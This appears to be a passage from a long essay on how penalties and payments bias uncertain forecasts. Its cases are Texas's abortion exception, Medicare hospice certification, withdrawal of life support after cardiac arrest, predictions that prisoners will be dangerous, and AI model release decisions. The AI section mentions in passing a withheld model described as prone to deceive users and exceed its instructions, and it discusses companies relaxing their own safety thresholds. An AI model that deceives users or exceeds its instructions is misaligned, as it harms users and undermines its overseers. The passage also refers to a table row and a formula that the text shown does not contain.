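Texas banned most abortions in two steps. Senate Bill 8 (SB 8), which took effect in September 2021, prohibited them once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, usually at about six weeks of pregnancy, and left enforcement to private lawsuits. The Human Life Protection Act, a nearly total ban, took effect in August 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected abortion nationally.

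The exception in the 2022 ban depends on a forecast of danger. The Supreme Court of Texas' *State of Texas v. Zurawski* sets out the wording. A doctor using "reasonable medical judgment" must find that the patient has a life-threatening physical condition, caused or made worse by the pregnancy. The condition must put her at risk of death, or at serious risk of substantial damage to a major bodily function, unless she has an abortion. The ban doesn't specify how large the risk of death must be.

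A doctor who performs an illegal abortion faces up to 99 years in prison, as ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported in February 2026. The Act also requires a civil penalty of at least $100,000 and the loss of the doctor's license. Prosecutors cannot charge the patient. The Act has no penalty for a doctor who wrongly refuses to perform an abortion, although the patient might sue.

Many hospitals behaved as if the Act required death to be close, though it does not. In the summer of 2021, lawyers for two Dallas hospitals told doctors to offer an abortion only if they could document severe infection or bleeding, according to a ProPublica investigation published in 2025. A doctor who waits for an infection no longer has to forecast one and can be almost certain that the exception applies, as the 98% row of the table requires, but only because the patient has become ill.

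This matters most when a patient's waters break long before the fetus could survive outside the womb (previable PPROM). The fetus will probably die whatever anyone does, and the patient's risk of infection grows with every hour. Amanda Zurawski was 17 weeks pregnant when this happened. Her doctors knew she would lose the baby, but its heart was still beating, so they sent her home and told her to stay near the hospital. Three days later she developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She spent three days in intensive care and lost the use of one fallopian tube.

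### What waiting did to patients

Anjali Nambiar and colleagues collected some of the first figures in *Maternal morbidity and fetal outcomes among pregnant women at 22 weeks’ gestation* (2022). They reviewed the records of 28 women who came to the two Dallas hospitals with severe complications over eight months, 26 of them with PPROM. Under the hospitals' new policy, doctors had to wait for an emergency before ending these pregnancies. One baby survived. *Slow Harm After Dobbs v. Jackson Women’s Health Organization*, a 2026 review, reports that 57% of the women suffered serious harm to their health, compared with 33% of women who ended the pregnancy at once in states without such laws. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The comparison group came from another study, and those women may have differed in other ways.

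A later study, *Maternal Morbidity following Periviable Prelabor Rupture of Membranes* by Ghafir, Fahl and colleagues, compared patients at three Houston hospitals before and after SB 8. It covered 161 women whose waters had broken before 22 weeks. Before the law, doctors offered every such patient a choice between ending the pregnancy and waiting, and about half ended it. Afterward, doctors offered an abortion only once the patient had an infection or was bleeding heavily.

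| Outcome | Before SB 8 (96 women) | After SB 8 (65 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Sepsis, transfusion or intensive care | 22.9% | 35.4% |
| Babies who survived to leave the hospital | 1 | 5 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Ghafir and colleagues estimated that the risk of sepsis had tripled (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2 times). For every 100 women, there were about 20 more cases of sepsis and about seven more surviving babies, though the survival figure is based on very small numbers. People who value fetal life highly will give those seven great weight. But the Supreme Court of Texas later held that a doctor may offer an abortion for PPROM without waiting for the patient to fall ill, which would mean the refusals were mistaken even under a law written to protect the fetus.

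ProPublica used statewide hospital discharge records to compare women who lost a pregnancy between 13 and 22 weeks in the nine quarters before SB 8 with those who did in the nine quarters after. The share with sepsis rose from 2.9% to 4.5%, or about 75 additional hospital stays. The rate rose most among women whose fetus might still have had a heartbeat when they arrived. It also rose among women whose fetus had already died, although the ban did not forbid treating them. That suggests something else contributed, such as hospitals recording sepsis more thoroughly or doctors hesitating even when treatment required no exception.

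Live Action, an anti-abortion group, complained that ProPublica had not shared its data or methods, and quoted a scholar who thought there was "less here than meets the eye". ProPublica did publish a detailed account of its method, in which it acknowledged that changes in record-keeping might explain part of the rise. Other evidence is consistent with ProPublica's finding. Amanda Nagle and colleagues found that blood transfusions during pregnancy loss in Texas were 15% above expected levels from July 2022 to September 2023, according to PRB, a population research organization.

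### One law, two cities

Comparing Dallas with Houston gives the best evidence that the doctor's own risk matters. After seeing Nambiar's results, the lawyers at the two Dallas hospitals helped doctors write language for medical records that would justify an abortion for PPROM. Austin Dennard, one of the doctors, summed up the lawyers' message as "We have your back". One of the hospitals required a second doctor's approval and a copy of the study in the patient's file.

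In Houston, most large hospitals either advised against abortions in these cases or left each doctor to decide, with no promise of legal help. Judy Levison, a doctor there, asked her department chair to change the policy. She recalled him saying that the hospital could lose tens of millions of dollars in state funds if it did. ProPublica found no reports that the state had ever withdrawn funding from a hospital for this reason.

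The sepsis rate rose 29% in the Dallas region and 63% in the Houston region. The regions may differ in other ways, and not every hospital in either followed the majority. But the same statute applied in both, so its wording alone cannot explain the gap. The Dallas hospitals lowered K in the formula by sharing the doctor's risk, even though the maximum sentence stayed the same.

### Did doctors misread a clear law?

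Zurawski, other patients and two doctors sued Texas, arguing that the exception was so unclear that doctors were refusing abortions it allowed. A trial judge protected any doctor who used "good faith judgment" and widened the exception to cover any pregnancy that was unsafe to continue. In May 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas reversed that ruling. It held that a life-threatening condition is one that could kill the patient, that her death need not be imminent, and that a doctor who tells such a patient the law forbids an abortion is "simply wrong".

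The Court also argued that an objective standard protects doctors better than a good-faith standard, which would let prosecutors examine a doctor's motives and opinions about abortion. Under the objective standard, the state has to prove that no reasonable doctor would have reached the same conclusion, so an honest doctor whose colleagues disagree is safe as long as the minority view is reasonable. But good faith alone is no defense if the doctor's judgment was unreasonable, and the doctor may not learn whether it was reasonable until a trial.

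The state's medical expert testified that many doctors had misunderstood the exception and that patients had received worse care as a result, but said that "the law is quite clear". Texas Alliance for Life (2026), an anti-abortion group, similarly argues that Texas law had always allowed doctors to treat Porsha Ngumezi and Nevaeh Crain, two women who died. The group welcomed the state medical board's decision to discipline three doctors for failing to provide timely care.

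This argument is right about the text, and the Dallas hospitals show that doctors could act on it. But the argument doesn't explain why Houston hospitals kept refusing. In 2023 the legislature specifically protected doctors who treat PPROM, and in 2024 the Court explained the exception, yet many Houston hospitals were still telling doctors to wait in the spring of 2025. Simple confusion should also lead some doctors to allow too much. The errors ProPublica documented were of allowing too little, as we would expect from the penalties, although its reporters were looking for refusals.

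Doctors also had reason to doubt that reading the law correctly would keep them safe. In 2023 Damla Karsan, one of the doctors in the Zurawski suit, asked a court to let her perform an abortion for Kate Cox. Cox was 20 weeks pregnant, her fetus had a fatal condition, and her two previous cesarean deliveries made another one riskier. A judge allowed the abortion. Attorney General Ken Paxton then wrote to three Houston hospitals, warning that the order would not protect them from felony charges or fines. The state's highest court set the order aside because the law required a doctor's reasonable medical judgment that the patient's complications posed the necessary risk (Justia's *In re State of Texas*). Karsan believed she had made that case, and Cox left Texas for the abortion.

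### The 2025 clarification

In June 2025 Texas passed the Life of the Mother Act, which took effect immediately (LegiScan's *TX SB31*, 2025). It put the same medical exception into all the state's abortion laws and kept the ban on elective abortions, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). It also confirmed that the danger does not have to be imminent and that prosecutors must prove that no reasonable doctor would have performed the abortion.

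The Act required the state medical board to train doctors, after the board had declined for years to give detailed guidance. The course has 43 slides and nine example cases, including one about a patient whose waters break early. It doesn't cover patients whose chronic illnesses make pregnancy more dangerous, such as Tierra Walker, who had diabetes and high blood pressure. More than 90 doctors were involved in her care before she died, and her records do not show that any of them offered to end the pregnancy. The board's president told ProPublica that a doctor would not have to wait for clots or seizures in such a case, but the doctor must still judge how much risk is enough to justify ending the pregnancy.

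In the earlier table, the clarification should move doctors from the second row toward the third, because it makes a conviction less likely without shortening the sentence. The disciplinary cases push doctors toward the fourth row by making refusal risky too, though a doctor will fear a professional sanction much less than prison. Nobody has yet shown how much either change helped patients, and the studies of sepsis and transfusions all stop in 2023. Karsan has said that having to defend a decision "is still scary".

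### A six-month prognosis that pays

Medicare's hospice benefit uses the same six-month limit as Oregon's assisted dying law, but it rewards certifying that a patient meets the limit. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, describes the rules in *Hospice services* (2026). When a patient enters hospice, a hospice doctor and the patient's own doctor must certify that the patient will probably live six months or less if the illness runs its normal course. The patient agrees to give up other treatment for the illness and receives care aimed at comfort.

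The certification lasts 90 days. The hospice doctor can renew it for another 90 days and then for any number of 60-day periods, as long as the patient still appears to have six months or less to live. The patient's own doctor doesn't have to agree to the renewals. Patients can leave at any time and return to ordinary treatment, so a mistaken certification is mostly reversible, except when a patient gives up a treatment that would have worked and finds out too late.

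Medicare pays the hospice for every day a patient is enrolled, whether or not anyone visits. In 2024 the payment averaged about $191 a day and the cost about $168. At that margin, a 19-day stay earns a profit of about $440 and a 291-day stay about $6,700. Medicare lowers the daily rate for routine care after 60 days, but long stays are still more profitable because patients need the most care at the beginning and the end. The patients whose prognosis was most wrong are therefore often the most profitable. An earlier MedPAC report (2025) found that payments in 2023 exceeded the extra cost of caring for patients by 14%, which gave hospices a strong incentive to enroll them.

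Half of the hospice patients who died in 2024 had stayed for 19 days or less, and more than a quarter had enrolled only in their last week. But the average stay was almost 100 days, because one patient in ten had stayed for at least 291. Patients with stays of more than 180 days accounted for over 60% of Medicare's hospice spending. Medicare spent $6.6 billion on care for people who had already been in hospice for a year.

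For-profit hospices keep patients for an average of 120 days, compared with 71 at nonprofits. The for-profits enroll more people with slow diseases, but the gap remains among patients with the same kind of illness, such as neurological conditions (194 days compared with 129). In 2023 the for-profits made a margin of 13.7% on Medicare patients, while the nonprofits lost 1.3%. A long stay doesn't prove that a doctor made a bad forecast, since some patients with a six-month prognosis will always live longer.

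### When the payment changes, so do the patients

Medicare caps its payments to each hospice, which makes it possible to see how hospices respond when their incentives change. Each year Medicare multiplies the number of patients at a hospice by a fixed amount, and the hospice must repay anything it received above the total. In 2026 the amount per patient is $35,361, which covers about 178 days of routine care. The cap applies to the whole hospice, so a few long stays won't push it over the cap if many other patients die quickly. A hospice close to its cap gains nothing from keeping a long-stay patient, but each new patient raises the cap.

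Coe and Rosenkranz, cited by MedPAC, studied hospices from 2001 to 2018. In the last quarter of the year, those near the cap enrolled 5.8% more patients and discharged 4.3% more alive. The additional patients seemed healthier than average. A patient's life expectancy doesn't depend on the hospice's accounts, so some of these decisions must have been made for financial reasons. The effect was small, at about one or two additional enrollments per hospice each year and one additional live discharge every two or three years.

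In 2024, 19.1% of hospice discharges were of living patients. This includes people who improved, changed their minds or moved away, so it is not an error rate. Very high rates are more suspicious. Among hospices with more than 30 discharges in 2023, one in ten discharged at least 56% of its patients alive. Hospices above the cap have longer stays and more live discharges, even for similar diagnoses, and MedPAC thinks they are probably admitting people who don't qualify.

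Government reviewers have found problems more serious than optimism. California's state auditor reported dozens of hospices licensed at a single address in Los Angeles County and the possible use of stolen medical identities. Medicare examined claims from 668 hospices in Arizona, California, Nevada and Texas and had expelled 122 of them (18%) from the program by June 2025. Those four states had seen a rush of new hospices, so that rate is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

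Despite these payments, many patients still enroll in hospice only days before death. MedPAC attributes this to doctors who put off discussing hospice, patients who want to keep trying treatment, and payments that reward other kinds of care. Paying by the day encourages early enrollment of patients who will probably live a long time, but it does much less for a cancer patient whose doctor waits until the last week to mention hospice.

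### When is a prognosis false?

If Medicare pays for hospice care for a patient who was not dying, the government can try to recover the money under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for claims that a company knew to be false. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Aseracare, Inc* (2019) concerned a chain of about 60 hospices that three former employees had accused of billing for patients who did not qualify. The government alleged that managers set aggressive monthly quotas for new patients and that doctors signed certifications without properly reading the records.

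The government identified about 2,180 patients for whom AseraCare had billed at least a year of continuous care. The government's medical expert reviewed the records of 223 of them and concluded that 123, or 55%, had not been eligible. Patients with such long stays were the most likely to have been enrolled too early, so the error rate among all of AseraCare's patients was probably much lower. AseraCare's experts disagreed with the government's expert about the prognoses, and nobody claimed that the records were forged.

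The appeals court held that a prognosis is not false merely because another reasonable doctor disagrees with it. The government needs further evidence, such as proof that the doctor certified a patient without reviewing the records (Carlton Fields' *US v. AseraCare*). The court sent the case back so that the government could use evidence about the company's practices as well as its own expert's opinion.

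The court's test protects honest doctors, who would otherwise risk triple damages whenever a patient lived unexpectedly long. It also makes a biased prognosis hard to punish. Suppose reasonable doctors put a patient's chance of dying within six months at 35% to 65%. A hospice whose doctors always choose the top of that range will enroll many more patients than one whose doctors choose the middle, but each certification would pass the test.

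### The same uncertainty, opposite errors

The Texas standard is similar. In both systems, a prognosis that a reasonable doctor could make is lawful even if other doctors disagree. The results differ because the two systems reward and penalize doctors differently.

| | Texas abortion exception | Medicare hospice benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor must forecast | Risk of death or serious injury without an abortion | Death within six months |
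| Cost or reward for a mistaken permission | Up to 99 years in prison | Daily payments, with a small risk of damages |
| Cost of a mistaken refusal | Little, until the recent disciplinary cases | Lost income |
| Can the patient reverse the permission? | No | Mostly |
| Error that the incentives encourage | Waiting until the patient is ill | Enrolling and keeping patients who live for years |

The comparison between the two systems is loose, because an abortion and a hospice stay differ in far more than the doctor's incentives. The comparisons within each system are stronger. Dallas and Houston had the same law but different legal support, and hospices near the cap had the same eligibility rule as other hospices but different finances. In both cases, decisions differed even though the required forecast was the same.

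Rewards and penalties can change a prognosis without the doctor lying, because an uncertain prognosis leaves a range of answers that an honest person could give. A monthly quota or a warning from a hospital lawyer can determine which one the doctor gives. A second opinion helps only if the second doctor has different incentives. Karsan once wanted to offer an abortion to a patient who was bleeding at 15 weeks, but her hospital required two doctors to agree, and the specialist she consulted disagreed. The specialist may have been right about the medicine, but either doctor could have gone to prison for wrongly approving the abortion.

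## Errors that the decision itself hides

People can catch a biased forecaster by comparing past forecasts with what happened. When a forecast is used to permit an irreversible action, this check often fails because the action prevents the outcome that would have tested the forecast. If a patient takes a lethal drug three weeks after a six-month prognosis, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was right.

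### How the record goes wrong

Suppose doctors forecast that 100 comatose patients will never recover, and are wrong about 20. They withdraw life support from 90, who all die. The families of the other 10 refuse to allow this, and 2 of those 10 recover. If the hospital counts every death as a correct forecast, it records 98 correct forecasts out of 100, although only 80 were correct.

The hospital could instead count only the 10 patients who stayed on life support. That gives the right rate, 8 out of 10, but only because the families' refusals happened to be unrelated to the patients' chances. If the patients whose families refused were mostly young and otherwise healthy, 5 of the 10 might recover, and the hospital would conclude that its forecasts were wrong half the time.

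A decision can affect the record in different ways.

| | Example | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved outcome | A patient expected to die within six months takes a lethal drug after three weeks | Nothing about how long the patient would have lived |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | Doctors expect a patient never to wake, withdraw life support, and the patient dies | A correct forecast, even if the patient would have woken |
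| Self-defeating forecast | Doctors expect a heart attack, treat the patient, and no heart attack follows | A false alarm, even if the treatment prevented the heart attack |

A forecast may be most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. But anyone who later learns from the record alone may conclude that the treated patients were never in danger, and stop treating similar patients.

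### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They measure the error of a forecasting rule on the cases that arise once people act on it. If θ is the rule and D(θ) is the set of cases and outcomes that result from using it, then:

performative risk of θ = average error of θ over D(θ)

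Ordinary statistics assumes that D stays the same whichever rule people use. Suppose that 40% of a group of comatose patients would die even with full treatment, and that doctors treat patients less intensively when the forecast is worse:

actual death rate = 40% + 0.5 × forecast death rate

A forecaster predicts that 40% of patients will die, and 60% do. When the forecaster raises the forecast to 60%, the death rate rises to 70%, and at a forecast of 70% it reaches 75%. The forecast and the death rate match at 80%. Perdomo and colleagues would call this forecast performatively stable, because the outcomes no longer give the forecaster a reason to change it. The forecast is also perfectly calibrated, but half of the patients who die would have lived with full treatment, and comparing forecasts with deaths could not reveal this.

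Trying to make forecasts more accurate can make outcomes worse. If the forecaster predicts death for everyone, 90% die. The average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, falls from 0.16 to 0.10 because the outcome has become more certain. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a stable rule from an optimal one, which has the lowest performative risk. In this example, the optimal forecast is to predict death for everyone, which also leads to the most deaths.

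A self-defeating forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. If 60% of patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and each 10 points on the forecast leads to treatment that lowers the actual rate by 5 points, the forecast settles at 40%. This matches the observed rate but understates the risk to anyone who goes untreated.

In these examples, the forecast changes only the outcome. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this outcome performativity. A rule can also change which cases fall under it, as when a developer trims a training run to stay below a compute threshold.

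### Life support after cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops, the brain quickly runs short of oxygen. Doctors can often restart the heart, but many patients remain in a coma. Most deaths from brain injury after cardiac arrest happen because doctors forecast a poor outcome and life support is withdrawn, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025).

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, an imaginary 62-year-old patient. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his family and doctor agree to let him die. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. The doctor will probably remember the death as confirming the forecast and may be more confident about the next patient.

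Research on the tests has the same weakness. University of Florida's *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors Contributing to...* (2025) reviewed 221 studies. Of these, 49% mentioned the problem, and 19% also described steps to reduce it. Only one reported keeping the test being studied out of decisions to withdraw life support. In the others, a bad result could have helped cause a death that researchers then counted as evidence that the test was accurate.

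In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the missing outcomes using records of 2,391 patients treated in Pittsburgh from 2010 to 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left the hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or left without regaining consciousness. The other 1,431 died in ways that left their chances uncertain. Three or four experts reviewed each of these cases and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

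| Chance of recovery | All experts put it lower | At least one expert put it this high | All experts put it this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 36.2% of cases | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 69.0% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 85.8% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8% emphasized in the paper includes any patient to whom even one expert gave a 1% chance. All the experts saw at least a 10% chance in only 18 cases. Of the 1,431 patients, 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, not after a withdrawal based on their brain injury. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have held back some treatments.

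The experts may also be wrong. They knew that the patients had died, and their training and experience came from the same distorted record. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and hid the outcome, the experts usually rated recovery as more likely than not. This shows that they can recognize clear cases of recovery, but not how well they judge doubtful ones. Without the experts' judgments, the data leave a wide range of possibilities. If every uncertain patient would have died or stayed unconscious, 26% of the whole group could have recovered, and if every one would have recovered, 86% could have.

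Another way to estimate the missing outcomes is to compare patients whose doctors withdrew life support within about three days with similar patients who stayed on it longer. Using data from a large North American trial, researchers matched 916 patients of each kind by age, medical history, hospital and details of the cardiac arrest. Of those who stayed on life support, 25% survived and 16% had a good functional recovery. If these rates held across the United States, about 2,300 people who die each year after early withdrawal might otherwise have survived, nearly 1,500 of them with a good recovery.

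Those figures are probably too high, because the matching left out reflexes and brain scans. Doctors had seen some of these results and may have withdrawn support from the patients who looked worst. But doctors also later withdrew support from some of the comparison patients, which would bias the figures downward.

### Where doctors rarely withdraw support

*External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct check, because it used a South Korean registry in which doctors had withdrawn life support from only 12 of 1,373 patients. Four days after their cardiac arrest, 660 patients were still unconscious without sedation. Six months later, 108 of them (16.4%) could manage daily life independently. A doctor who forecast a poor outcome for all 660 would have been right 84% of the time, but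 withdrawing life support on that basis would have killed those 108 people.

Recovery can also start late. *Late Awakening Is Common in Settings Without Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports that 477 patients in the same registry woke, 116 of them more than 72 hours after doctors had finished rewarming them from a cooling treatment. Of those 116, 78 had a good outcome. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest.

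Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. The table shows how often patients who recovered well had received a bad test result.

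| Bad result | South Korea | Germany, first week | Germany, second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 0 of 71 | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Severely abnormal brain waves | 0 of 43 | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| High blood level of an enzyme from damaged nerve cells | 3 of 56 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
| No response in the brain to stimulation of a nerve in the arm | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |

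(The German study set a higher limit for the enzyme, which reduces false alarms.)

Brain scans also gave false warnings in South Korea, where they had shown widespread swelling in 9 of 99 patients who recovered well. But no Korean patient who recovered well had bad results on any two of the recommended tests. In Germany there was one such patient in the first week and none in the second. An Italian study in which doctors did not withdraw life support found no errors when two tests both gave bad results.

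This is good evidence that doctors can identify some hopeless cases reliably. It is weaker than it sounds when described as "no errors", because few of the patients who recovered had been given any particular pair of tests. For some pairs of tests in the Korean data, the results are consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 31%. For the full European procedure, which requires at least two bad signs, the upper limit on that rate was 3.4%.

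Patients in these studies may also differ from patients elsewhere whose life support is withdrawn. Goetze and colleagues checked this by examining 39 patients they had excluded because of early withdrawal. Those patients had worse test results than the patients who did badly despite continued treatment. For instance, 48% of the excluded patients had no brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the other group. A statistical model estimated at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data.

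Most of the German withdrawals therefore probably did not deprive a patient of a good recovery. But the model was trained on patients who stayed on life support, so its estimates for those who were withdrawn depend on the same test results meaning the same thing in both groups. It also gave one 36-year-old whose support was withdrawn only a 20% chance of a poor outcome. That patient had serious illnesses besides the brain injury, which may explain the withdrawal.

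*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* adds some reassurance from a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients there stayed on support despite poor test results and were still unconscious or unresponsive when they left. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries among them.

### Waiting and combining tests

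Current guidelines respond to hidden errors by making doctors wait and by requiring more than one bad sign. The American Heart Association recommends combining test results no sooner than 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. For patients who were cooled, this usually means at least five days after the heart restarts. Resuscitation Council UK considers a poor outcome likely only if an unconscious patient has at least two signs from a fixed list after 72 hours or more.

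Waiting helps because patients who wake no longer need a forecast. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, 64% to 88% of the uncooled patients who eventually wake do so within 72 hours. The other 12% to 36% wake later, so 72 hours is a minimum wait, not a safe deadline. The German results also improved when doctors repeated the tests in the second week.

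Two tests protect patients best if their errors are unrelated, but sedatives can suppress both reflexes and brain waves, so tests of the two can mislead at the same time. The German patient who recovered after two bad results had failed those two tests.

This caution leaves many forecasts uncertain. The European procedure identified only 58% of the Korean patients who went on to do badly. The rest would need more observation, and some families would have to watch a relative stay on life support for weeks with little chance of recovery. Under the British guideline, doctors should also keep the prognosis separate from the discussion about withdrawal, which should consider the patient's wishes and other illnesses. This protects patients who would refuse treatment even with a fair chance of recovery, as well as those who would want it even with a small chance.

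Doctors do not always follow the rules. The American Heart Association states that early withdrawal because of a presumed poor prognosis "remains frequent".

### Patients freed by a court

Criminal law has hidden errors too, because a person whom the state locks up as dangerous has few chances to prove the forecast wrong. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had wrongly kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for mentally ill offenders after his prison sentence ended, without the review it gave other patients. The state then moved 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, which gave them a chance to prove the forecasts wrong.

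The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four years. In that time, about 20% assaulted someone, and fewer than 3% had to go back to a secure hospital. The patients' criminal records were only slightly related to their behavior after they returned to the community.

This evidence is valuable because the ruling applied to the whole group. If doctors had chosen whom to move, they would have picked the patients who seemed safest, and the low rate of violence would have shown little about the others. But many of the patients had aged during years of confinement, and the ordinary hospitals still supervised them. They might have been more violent if the state had released them directly into the community when they were young.

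The 20% figure refutes a forecast that most of these patients would be violent, but it is not a simple error rate. Someone who thought a one in five chance of assault justified confinement could accept the figure and still defend the old policy, although it would detain four people who would not commit an assault for every one who would.

### Texas prisoners

In Texas, a jury can impose a death sentence only if it finds a probability that the defendant will commit further violent crimes and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had never examined Thomas Barefoot testified at his trial that he would be dangerous. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that the unreliability of such long-term forecasts was "an established fact within the profession", as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Experts Say Texas Future Dangerousness Concept Is Based on Junk Science*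 recounts. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court allowed the testimony anyway, reasoning that the defense could challenge it and jurors could judge its worth. Texas executed Barefoot the next year, which ended any chance of checking the forecast.

Other prisoners lived long enough for the predictions about them to be partly checked. Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* (2004) examined 155 cases in which prosecutors had used experts to predict that a defendant would be dangerous. According to ABA Journal's *A Dangerous Assessment*, eight of the prisoners (5%) later committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that none killed again and 31 had no disciplinary record.

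The ABA Journal reports that the study counted the experts as wrong in 95% of the cases, but that figure is too simple a measure of their accuracy. Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing the death penalty, used a narrower definition of violence than the law, which also covers assaults that cause less injury. The prisoners also lived under close guard, and those whom Texas executed had less time to hurt anyone. A forecast of violence can prevent the violence it predicts if it leads to tighter security. The prison record may therefore make the experts look less accurate than they were, whereas deaths after withdrawal of life support have the opposite effect for doctors.

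Prisoners who left death row are a fairer test, since they had more contact with other people. Among the 155, those who had moved to the general prison population, some for decades, committed serious assaults at about the same rate. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* followed 92 capital murderers whose death sentences Texas commuted to life imprisonment between 1974 and 1988. Most were model prisoners, but two killed again, one in prison and one after release. That rate of 2% is low for a group that juries had judged dangerous, though not compared with the general public.

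Prisoners who won relief from their death sentences may also have differed from the ones Texas executed. A court that overturned a sentence may have seen weaker evidence that the prisoner was dangerous. The prisoners had also grown older. The 111 in *Life and death in the lone star state* (Cunningham, Sorensen and colleagues, 2011) had typically spent about ten years on death row before winning relief.

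Oregon asks capital juries a similar question. Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, in *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*, checked the records of 115 murderers there, including defendants whom juries had not considered dangerous. Fifty had death sentences and 65 had life sentences, and the records covered an average of 15 years in prison. The juries' forecasts had no relation to later violence. Juries that rejected the prediction of violence were right 90% of the time, but only because about 90% of all the prisoners stayed out of serious trouble. By the same arithmetic, a prediction of violence would have been right only about 10% of the time.

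The same base rate makes defense experts look accurate. They testified that 73 other capital defendants were unlikely to commit serious violence in prison, and none of the 73 committed a serious assault over an average of 4.4 years. If only one prisoner in 20 commits such an assault, a witness who always predicts good behavior will be right about 95% of the time, even if the witness can't tell which prisoners are dangerous.

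### Oregon patients who outlived their prognosis

Oregon's assisted dying records reveal a few wrong six-month prognoses because some patients wait before they take the drug. Of the 400 people who died from it in 2025, 24 (6%) had lived more than six months after receiving the prescription, according to the Oregon Health Authority. The share was also 6% in 2024 (23 of 376 deaths), according to the agency's *2024 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary*.

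We can't know whether doctors were right about most of the other 94%, because those patients took the drug before the six months were over. Suppose 1,000 patients all take the drug, and 200 of them would have lived more than six months without it. If 140 of those 200 take it within six months, the state will record only 60 who outlived their prognosis. The published figure would be 6%, although the forecast was wrong for 20%.

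The state could look only at patients who waited at least six months or died naturally before then, but they are not typical. A patient who feels well has a reason to put off taking the drug, while one who is getting rapidly worse may take it at once. The error rate among those who waited would therefore probably overstate the rate for the whole group. The 6% also leaves out patients who outlived the limit and then died without taking the drug, and those who are still alive.

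At least 6% of the people who took the drug would have lived longer than forecast, and the records cannot provide an upper limit. In London, 28% of patients expected to die within a year lived longer, which suggests that the true share could be much higher, but those patients had not asked to die, so the two groups may not be comparable.

### Withheld and released AI models

When an AI company decides not to release a model, that decision hides what the release would have caused. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so nobody will see what would have happened if the public had used it. The company can run more tests on the model, but these would only improve the forecast and could not show what millions of users, including some criminals, would have done.

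Releasing a model produces some evidence about whether it is dangerous, but a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a newly released model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After a year without one, the chance that the model is dangerous has fallen only to about 19%. A company that released 20 such models would have an 82% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, even though a fifth of its clearances were probably wrong. Smaller incidents are more common and so more informative, if somebody notices them.

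Safeguards can also hide whether a forecast was right. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections as a precaution against its use in making weapons. If no attack using the model ever comes to light, the protections may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help an attacker. The forecast of danger would look like a false alarm in both cases, and a company that removed the protections for that reason could be removing what had prevented an attack.

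If one developer withholds a model and a rival releases one of similar ability without strong safeguards, the rival model's first year provides some evidence about what the withheld model would have done. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between South Korea and Pittsburgh, because the two models may differ in the traits that led one company to hold back. For example, a rival's harmless release would provide little evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra unless the rival's model was also prone to deceive its users and exceed its instructions.

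## How AI companies respond to their own thresholds

AI companies write their own thresholds, unlike Texas doctors and American hospices, who work under rules written by others. A company also tests its own models against those thresholds and bears the burden if a model crosses one. As a model gets close, the company can prepare the required safeguards early, lean toward finding that the model has not crossed the threshold, move the threshold, or relax the safeguard. Moving the threshold or relaxing the safeguard can be justified, because the company may have set the original threshold badly, but to outsiders a correction can look the same as an excuse.

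Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and logged the changes.

### Preparing early

Anthropic hoped that its policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. In its February 2026 review, the company credited the policy for its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Staff developed increasingly accurate classifiers because they had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

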